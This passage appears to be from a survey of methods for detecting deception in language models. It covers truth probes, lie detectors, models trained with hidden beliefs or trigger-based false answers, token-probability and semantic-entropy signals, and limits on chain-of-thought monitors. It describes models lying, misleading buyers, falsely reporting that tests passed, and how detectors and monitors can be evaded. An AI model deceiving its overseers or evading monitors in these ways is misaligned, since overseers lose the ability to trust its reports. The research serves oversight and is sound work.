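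### Features that aren't knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can behave consistently under negation, as truth does. One label may therefore not be enough to identify truth.

Any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0 defines a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. For example, h could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Italy?" both have 14 letters, so this probe would confidently answer yes to both.

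A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected loss, because the original loss is lower when a probe calls both answers false than when it calls both true, as the last two rows of the table show, and Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for that difference. Replacing both probabilities for any single question with one minus themselves leaves the corrected loss unchanged. Doing this wherever an existing probe disagrees with a chosen rule therefore produces a probe that follows the rule and has the same loss.

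Swapping true and false for all the questions together leaves one bit undecided, while swapping them separately for each question leaves one bit undecided per question. Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions from each dataset, so 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of answers would have the same loss.

The probes researchers use can't express all of these. A linear probe draws one flat boundary through the activations, and training tends to find whichever feature stands out most. The method could still work if truth usually stands out, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when another feature stands out more.

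In one experiment, researchers wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

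In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the question at hand. It only showed her, as an anti-capitalist, giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half the probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other topics. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

Probes trained on labelled answers did well throughout, so these results don't show that truth was missing from the activations. Some models were also less affected by the distractions. One trained to follow instructions showed a clear effect only after Alice's opinion was repeated several times. But an overseer without labels wouldn't know which feature her probe had found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the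 "Yes" and "No" versions, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

Alice is a more serious problem than "Banana", because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a language model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs are often fairly consistent, so requiring more logical consistency wouldn't exclude them, and Alice's beliefs would also pass the test with "and". Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to contain many features of this kind, whereas Burns had suggested there might be only a few, which would let researchers list them and pick out the model's own beliefs.

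Even a long list might need few labels. Suppose a search found 1,000 consistent features, each of which could be read in two opposite ways, giving 2,000 candidates. If each labelled question ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 11 questions would be enough to identify the right one. But it is hard to find questions on which the important candidates disagree. "What is true" and "what human experts think is true" match on every question the experts get right, and for most subjects researchers can only get labels from experts.

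### What a belief would have to do

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't guarantee that it detects beliefs, either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had used to train probes on thousands of statements marked true or false. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject not included in their training.

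Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, producing statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored roughly 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

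In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers later proposed four requirements for a state to count as a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state usually matches the truth on questions the model should be able to answer. If it didn't, beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. Someone trying to understand an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, and for those, truth coincides with properties such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online.

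*Coherence* means that the state is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model wouldn't believe that it was both even and odd. The weakness of coherence, as Farquhar and colleagues found, is that too many things other than beliefs also have it.

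*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works for every subject. It rules out most of the rewritten probes in the second theorem, which reverse their answers for only some questions. It still allows a probe that reverses all of its answers or one that always follows Alice. But models may not be very uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated.

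The last requirement is *use*, which means that the model must rely on the state when it generates text. This is close to one of Harding's conditions. Suppose researchers tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If they push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and its answer changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

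How a model uses its internal structure can show which side is true only if the model is trying to answer correctly. Reversing the beliefs of such a model should make it perform worse. Marks and Tegmark tried a reversal by altering a model's activations while asking it whether statements were true. But if a model always lied, reversing its beliefs would make its answers more accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, and that the two would behave quite differently. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with the mouse that hates cheese and plans badly.

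Only two of the four requirements, coherence and uniformity, don't need truth labels or a standard of good performance. Even these need someone who can recognise that two sentences mean the same thing or contradict each other.

### If any mapping will do

In *causal abstraction*, researchers also use interventions, but to test more detailed hypotheses about how a network works. They propose an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as checking whether two numbers are equal, and look for a mapping between the network's activations and those steps. They then run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold the result of a step with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

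Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the mapping can be as complicated as researchers like. Any algorithm that performs a task can then pass perfectly on any network that performs the same task, given four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one, as with strings of text;
- no layer of the network loses information about the input;
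- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if different inputs always produce different activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps and choose activations that produce the right output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

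Unrestricted mappings can make it impossible to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose a coding model reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. One algorithm works out that the program failed and reports the opposite. Another wrongly concludes that it passed and reports that. If both algorithms match everything the model writes, researchers using unrestricted mappings could find either one in the same network.

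Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such mappings in practice. They used small language models from the Pythia series and sentences in which one of two people gives the other something, so that the model has to name the recipient. Flexible mappings matched a simple algorithm to the models perfectly before any training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. (Flexibility has practical limits, however. In an experiment with a smaller network, even the flexible mappings failed to match one of three algorithms, apparently because they weren't powerful enough.)

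Restricting the mappings makes the test informative again. Sutter and colleagues tried linear mappings, which could only rotate or reflect the activations. With these, the match improved roughly in step with the largest model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training. Testing on new examples also helped, because the flexible mappings did badly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in their training data.

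Choosing linear mappings means assuming that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that don't, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model non-linearly storing a variable that it uses. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for now. But researchers can't use it to determine which end of a direction means "true", because reversing a direction is also a linear operation.

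### Probes that start with labels

Researchers who want to detect lies usually supply labels from the start, often by telling a model to lie about something it knows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This assumes that a model says what it believes when nobody asks it to lie, much as the coin reporter's overseer assumed that the reporter believed what he saw in good light. If the assumption holds, the labels show which side of the probe corresponds to truth, but the probe may not work on other kinds of lies.

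A perfect score doesn't settle whether a probe has detected what a model believes. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 for every change of subject. But the answers followed the same template in all three subjects, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

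Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the instructions that set up a model's task. Using the one probe that worked best across all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight raised it by 0.108. An overseer who knew in advance how a model was likely to deceive her could get some of that larger gain.

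It also matters whether anyone told the model to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that each stated a fact, then asked it about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini then judged whether it had. The table shows how well probes transferred between the two settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on deceptive responses and its accuracy on honest ones, so guessing scores 50%.

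| Deception in training | Deception in testing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

The last row matters most to overseers because they need to catch spontaneous lies, while instructed lies are easy to produce. The 89.3% score is encouraging, but it was the best result from several ways of training and applying the probes. Probes that also had to identify the kind of deception transferred much worse. After training on instructed deception, they correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. After training on spontaneous deception, they correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

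Luikham also found evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share an internal cause. The directions that separated deceptive from honest responses in the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and chance would give about 0.01. When Luikham pushed the model's activations away from instructed deception in the spontaneous scenarios, the average score for omission fell from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100. The directions that worked best came from activations at the end of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception trained and tested at that position scored only 53%.

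The evidence comes from one model and invented scenarios, and depends on the judge's labels. Luikham checked 120 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with 82–85% of them. The judge sometimes labelled replies as omissions when they answered the question but left out irrelevant details. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect incomplete answers.

Labelled probes haven't solved the problem of Alice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. The test was whether the probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character, where recognising the character isn't enough.

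Even a perfect probe for false statements would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Mary did the same when she said that her former boyfriend had mononucleosis, and detecting her deception requires knowing what she wanted her listener to conclude.

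*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that lies a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. To test prompted lies, the researchers told 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. Probes generally did better on the more capable models, which is reassuring. The researchers also rechecked a well-known earlier result, in which probes had caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. The figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected an error in how the original code set the threshold.

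Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One of these acted on the belief that its user was a woman. It chose feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On such models, an established kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of only about 50%. A new kind, which reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model lied, reached 65%. On prompted lies by the same models before this training, both kinds scored between 81% and 85%. The researchers conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other ways of auditing it.

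Cooney and colleagues knew that these models were lying because the models stated the hidden belief in their chain of thought. Without that evidence, they could not have ruled out that a model trained to say something false had come to believe it, or was repeating it by reflex without believing anything. In either case, a probe that found no lie would be right. They examined seven earlier families of models trained to have hidden behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Because establishing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, researchers can't test a probe on lies that nothing else reveals, which are the lies an overseer would most need it to detect.

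## Do signals that ignore meaning detect deception in practice?

Trained probes need access to a model's activations, and they need labelled lies to learn from. Token probabilities are easier to obtain. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for many models researchers can see how probable each token was. By the renaming proof, an average of these probabilities can't define deception, but the average could still help detect it, for example if models tended to assign lower probabilities to their own false statements than to their true ones.

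### Token probability and reported belief

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) compared this signal with one that depends on meaning, the model's own report of how likely its answer is to be true. They tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B) on three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each. DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios in which a conflict of interest or outside pressure gives the model a reason to mislead someone. The 334 items from MASK cover known facts and requests for disinformation.

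After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true, on a ten-step scale from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". It also rated how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which the researchers call commitment. They then averaged the probabilities of all tokens in the response, including the reasoning.

Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled deceptive responses after reading the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. It flagged a response only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead, so ordinary mistakes didn't count. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its flags, and it caught 89% of the responses they considered deceptive. The labels are still far from perfect, since three other AI judges agreed with GPT-5-Nano on only 70–82% of a balanced sample.

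The most useful results come from prompts that didn't ask for a false answer. These prompts produced almost no deception on ThoughtCrime, but the monitor flagged 47% of Qwen's responses and 57% of GLM's on DeceptionBench, and 27% and 22% on MASK. The table shows each signal's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random flagged response as more suspicious than a random unflagged one, where guessing scores 0.5.

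| Model and benchmark | Low reported belief | Low probability of "True" | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.710 | 0.603 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.643 | 0.522 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.737 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | not available | 0.754 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.677 | not available | not available |

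For Qwen and GLM, token probability was weaker than reported belief every time, though it was well above guessing for GLM on MASK. The middle column helps to explain why it was weaker. There, researchers showed the model its answer in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. This test also uses token probabilities, but of words the researchers chose for their meaning. It beat the average over all tokens in three of four cases.

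The exception is GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, where token probability did better than reported belief. This result is based on only 33 flagged responses for token probability and 27 for reported belief. The two confidence intervals barely overlap, so the difference may be real, but building a detector on it would be unwise.

Token probability also moved in different directions in different models. When the researchers asked for false answers on ThoughtCrime, average token probability fell by 0.047 to 0.068 in GPT-OSS and by 0.016 to 0.029 in GLM, but rose by 0.017 to 0.038 in Qwen. An overseer who learned from GPT-OSS to treat improbable words as a sign of falsehood would suspect Qwen's truthful answers instead of its false ones.

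Averaging over the whole response may hide a better signal. In the same test, the average probability of the tokens in Qwen's final answer fell from 0.97 to between 0.77 and 0.85 when it answered falsely. For GPT-OSS, this average hardly changed. The researchers treat these numbers as a rough check because they couldn't always locate the answer. A detector that used only the answer might do better for some models, but someone would have to tell it which words were the answer.

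Expressed confidence was also a poor guide to deception. Using low commitment to detect it gave AUROCs between 0.558 and 0.732 for Qwen and GLM, and commitment was easy to manipulate. When the researchers told Qwen to sound as certain as possible while answering ThoughtCrime questions falsely, its average commitment to deceptive answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.1. In 78% of separate comparisons between two deceptive answers, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

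Reported belief has the best record of these signals, but it isn't obvious what it measures. In one DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen had to describe a counterfeit luxury item so that customers would think it was genuine. It suggested stressing the item's resemblance to luxury goods without naming a brand, then rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". Marketing advice can't be factually incorrect in any simple sense, so the rating looks more like an admission that the advice was morally wrong. Such admissions are useful to an overseer, but a model could withhold them.

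### False answers installed by training

Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger. The trigger was a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to analyse. The signals had to separate false answers to questions with a trigger from correct answers to questions without one.

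In five of the six, token probability had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98, while reported belief scored between 0.62 and 0.85. Token probability, the signal that ignores meaning, often did better here. For Gemma-3-27B with the timestamp trigger, for example, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.81 for reported belief.

The sixth was Qwen2.5-72B with the woman's name as its trigger. It answered 97% of ordinary questions correctly and 94% of triggered ones falsely. On average, it reported a probability of 0.87 that its false answers were correct, almost the same as the 0.89 it reported for its correct ones. Reported belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so none detected the false answers much better than chance.

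It is unclear whether the signals missed any deception. Nobody had told these models to lie, their reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct, and the monitor flagged only 11–25% of the false answers in the six combinations. Qwen2.5 may have come to believe its false answers, in which case there was no lie to detect. By the same reasoning, some of token probability's successes with the other five may have come from detecting errors rather than lies.

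### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can word the same answer in many ways, which complicates using probabilities to measure its uncertainty. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before calculating the entropy. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published the best-known study of it in *Nature* in 2024.

To measure semantic entropy, researchers ask a model the same question several times. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The researchers then treat each group's share of the answers as its probability and calculate the ordinary entropy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, explains that without the grouping, differences in wording would inflate the entropy.

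Suppose three models each answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. The correct answer is Canberra.

| The ten answers | Entropy without grouping | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, in five wordings used twice each | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Five different cities, named twice each | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Sydney, in five wordings used twice each | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |

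Grouping answers by meaning separates the model that always answers correctly from the one that guesses, which ordinary entropy can't do here. It doesn't separate the first model from the third, which always gives the same wrong answer. Swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" turns the first row into the third, so the renaming proof applies here too. The person or model doing the grouping has to recognize when two sentences mean the same thing but doesn't have to judge which are true, so the method can't detect a consistent falsehood.

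*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the 2024 study with detecting confabulations, a subset of hallucinations, even on new kinds of question. Confabulations are arbitrary inventions that tend to change from one attempt to the next. A deliberate lie may change much less, especially if the model has a reason to be consistent.

Later results confirm that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from human writing and repeat confidently. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Probes trained on the models' activations reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

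Changing how the answers are sampled doesn't remove the problem. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations that Mistral's models made with certainty, as measured by semantic entropy. The models made more of these when the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, from 1 to 0.5.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar weakness within single long answers. The study checked the claims of four small Qwen3 models against the web and compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims, but their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Once a model has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of the text the model is continuing. For example, a model that has given someone the wrong profession can go on to describe a career in that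 profession with little uncertainty.

Comparing a model with a better-informed one provides some information that the model's own uncertainty does not. Chakrabarti measured how far each model's token probabilities differed from those of a larger model. After the first false claim, the smaller model's entropy halved within one token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. A classifier based on the disagreement identified unsupported tokens with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, without using claims labelled true or false. This is a grade (b) measure because the larger model's probabilities are the reference distribution, and they reflect what that model has learned about the world. The result concerns fabrication, which need not involve any attempt to deceive.

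### From prompted lies to trained ones

One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested uses probabilities less directly. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspect statement and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A classifier trained on labelled lies then learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow lies. The detector relies entirely on a symptom of lying, since there is no obvious reason why lying about one subject should affect answers about another.

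Cooney and colleagues compared this detector with two kinds of activation probe. They tested all three first on models prompted to lie, then on the models mentioned earlier that they had trained to hide something. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
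| Established activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a "did you lie?" question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The log-probability detector lost the most. The established probe's results were less poor by AUROC than by balanced accuracy, which suggests that its threshold was part of the problem. The researchers had set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. In the trained models, the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but most of its scores probably fell on the same side of the threshold. An overseer could choose a better threshold if she had labelled lies from the model in question, but she is unlikely to have them.

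Training isn't the only cause of the drop. The researchers also prompted untrained models to behave like the model that hides its belief about the user's gender. The log-probability detector and the established probe did little better than chance on these prompted versions too, so both seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie, whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted versions, which makes training a more likely explanation for its lower score on the trained ones.

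A judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, the best result. But the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, which gave the judge an advantage. They also had not told any model to keep clues out of its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that lie detectors can help direct audits, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. They think detectors are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. That seems right, and it fits the distinction between a symptom of deception and a definition of it. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could help an overseer decide which of a thousand transcripts to read first, but it could not establish that the others were honest.

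### Measures that start from the facts

If signals that ignore meaning are often weak, an alternative is to measure how a message changes someone's beliefs about the facts. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models hold conversations in four settings. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and the researchers checked how closely five measures followed the ratings.

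| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |
| How much the listener's beliefs change, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of statements that an AI judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements that an AI judge calls false | 0.609 |
| AI judge's average rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

The distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth matched human judgment best. Counting falsehoods did noticeably worse, which makes sense because people can mislead with true statements and say false things that nobody believes.

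The second row is more surprising because that measure doesn't use the truth. Suppose a buyer starts 50% confident about each of five features of a house. One seller tells the truth about all five, one at a time, and another lies about all five. If the buyer believes everything, each statement moves one belief by 0.5, so both sellers score 0.5 per statement on the second measure. On the first measure, the honest seller scores −0.5 and the liar scores +0.5.

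A measure that can't tell these sellers apart still had a correlation of 0.738, probably because speakers who changed the listener's mind in these conversations often changed it for the worse. The same measure would probably do badly on conversations that included good teachers. The gap between the first two rows is also small for the amount of data. If each conversation counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the top figure runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. The study gives only weak evidence that adding the truth improved the match with human ratings, although the example of the two sellers shows why an overseer would want to include the truth.

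These measures also depend on a simulated listener, and real people might react differently. A language model played the buyer or patient, and a language model estimated what that listener believed after each statement.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, instead examine how a response handles the facts that the model had in front of it. Their method comes from information manipulation theory, an account of human deception from the early 1990s. "Information" in this theory means facts, not bits. One language model splits the background material into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how much it matters to the task. Another then scores the response's treatment of each fact in four respects:

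- omission of the fact;
- distortion or fabrication;
- a change of subject to avoid it;
- vague or confusing language.

The method averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average across the facts. In one example, a model had to promote a college with low enrolment and no elite partnerships. Its response left out the lack of partnerships and talked about mentorship instead of enrolment. A count of false statements could miss this, as it would miss Mary's true but misleading reply about her former boyfriend. But the method could catch her reply only if the background material mentioned her date.

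With GPT-4o, the method had an AUROC of 0.935 on 600 responses to DeceptionBench scenarios labelled by human experts. GPT-4o scored 0.899 when simply asked whether each response was deceptive, so most of the performance comes from a model that understands the text. The best rival method, which also scored the model's reasoning, reached 0.931. When Cai and colleagues removed the four respects one at a time, removing distortion and fabrication lowered performance the most, which is further evidence that checking claims against the facts matters.

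Longer conversations were much harder. On 47 of them, the method's AUROC was only 0.654, and asking GPT-4o the simple question gave 0.399, which is worse than guessing. Measures that use content can therefore fail too, particularly when the deception builds over several turns.

### Why a symptom works, and why it may stop

Each of these signals depends on something that links it to deception or error. Semantic entropy works when false answers come from guessing, because guesses vary. Token probability may work on most of the models with triggers because a small amount of extra training doesn't always completely override answers that the model learned much earlier. Reported belief works when a model recognises that its answer is false and says so. A model can still deceive when any of these links no longer holds.

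Training can unintentionally break the link between a signal and deception. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices that contained no instructions to deceive and no confidence ratings. Afterwards, the model's token entropy was lower under every prompt they compared, including those that asked for correct answers. They interpret this as a general change in how the model writes, not a sign of deception. An alarm set for high entropy in the original model would have needed recalibrating. Reported belief was less affected. Under neutral prompts, its average hardly changed, and it still separated deceptive responses from the rest.

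Even training that makes a model more honest can weaken an entropy signal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" gives that answer with low entropy, just as it does a fact it is sure of. Answers that a model confidently makes up also have low entropy. The signal reversed on questions about citations, which someone has to look up to check.

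Deliberately training a model to lower the signal is a greater threat. If developers penalised a model for high semantic entropy, it could avoid the penalty by learning the right answers or by settling on one wrong answer and repeating it. The penalty would be the same in both cases, so it would not favour the right answers.

A penalty based on the facts doesn't have this flaw. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to sell houses while penalising it for leaving the simulated buyer's beliefs further from the truth. Consistent lying would not have reduced this penalty, because the buyer would still have ended up with false beliefs. The trained model scored 0.11 on this measure, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

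A seller can reduce the score in other ways, however. Saying nothing about the house leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged, and misleading the buyer about a feature that isn't on the list carries no penalty. The researchers also measured the improvement with the same score they had used in training. It is not yet known whether people would have found the new conversations less deceptive.

Neither Asad and colleagues nor Cooney and colleagues tested detectors against models that had learned to evade them. Asad and colleagues, for example, did not test models trained to manipulate their own belief reports. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to detect the lies.

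## What information quantities can guarantee an overseer

Many theorems in information theory set limits, like Shannon's on how short a code can be, that hold however clever the engineer, the monitor or the model is. These limits don't depend on a track record, whereas a detector that has caught every known lie may still fail on a model that has learned to evade it. An overseer can rely on the limits if she knows that their assumptions hold and can measure the quantities involved.

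### How much a model's reasoning can add

Some developers have one language model read another's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out the most such a monitor could achieve. In their setup, X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and Y is the property the overseer wants to know about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model writes Z after reading X, then writes O after reading both. Y depends only on X and O.

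They compare two ideal monitors, which know all the relevant probabilities and always make the best possible guess about Y. One sees only the prompt, and the other also reads the reasoning. If δ is the second monitor's advantage in accuracy, then:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning for someone who already knows the prompt. The formula uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about the property, reading it can raise accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.2, for example from 50% to 70%.

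Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about Kullback-Leibler divergence, halves this limit to √(I/2). For 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1, and a monitor can come very close to it. For example, if a model cheats half the time and the best guess from its reasoning is right 60% of the time, the reasoning carries almost exactly 0.02 nats.

A low limit means that no monitor could learn much from the reasoning, but a high limit doesn't guarantee that an overseer's own monitor learns anything. Accuracy is also a poor standard for rare behaviour. If a model cheats once in 100 tasks, a monitor that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, so reading the reasoning can add at most one percentage point. If some suspicious reasoning raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 20%, the best guess is still "no", so accuracy doesn't improve, even though any overseer would want to look at that case.

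### Informative about what?

Calculating I(Y;Z|X) takes examples labelled for Y. The mutual information between the reasoning and the output, I(O;Z|X), needs no labels, and the two are related:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The last term is the information the reasoning contains about the output beyond whether the output has the property. None of the terms can be negative, so if the reasoning contains no information about the output, it contains none about Y either, whatever Y is. A monitor can therefore gain from the reasoning only if I(O;Z|X) is positive.

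That isn't sufficient, because all the information could be in the last term. Suppose a coding model decides at random whether to indent with tabs or spaces, and independently whether to cheat. In its reasoning, it always states which indentation it chose but never whether it will cheat. The reasoning then shares 1 bit of information with the program, but none of it is about whether the program cheats.

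Earlier researchers found that monitors do better on tasks a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues consider this mixed evidence for monitoring. Such tasks guarantee that I(O;Z|X) is positive, but it is also positive when the reasoning only justifies an answer the model had already reached.

Meaning enters through Y, because someone has to choose the property and decide which outputs have it. The theorem holds whether Y is "the program cheats" or "the program has an even number of letters". Y must also depend only on the prompt and the output. This excludes lying in the usual sense, since an honest but mistaken reporter and an occasional liar can produce the same outputs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the overseer wants to know about the model itself, such as how much it understands about its situation.

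### The errors of real monitors

Real monitors rely on estimates of the true probabilities, which can be wrong in two ways. A monitor may misread the reasoning and predict the wrong output, or it may misjudge the property Y even when given the output. Anwar and colleagues express both errors as Kullback-Leibler divergences and prove that, if they add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's. If each error is 0.01 nats, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

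This result is more useful to an overseer, because a small ε means her monitor is nearly as good as any monitor of the same reasoning could be. She can estimate the first error by running the model repeatedly from the same reasoning and comparing its outputs with the monitor's predictions. She can remove this error by using the model to predict its own outputs. But she needs correct judgements of Y to estimate the second error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be larger for current models.

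### Mutual information as a training reward

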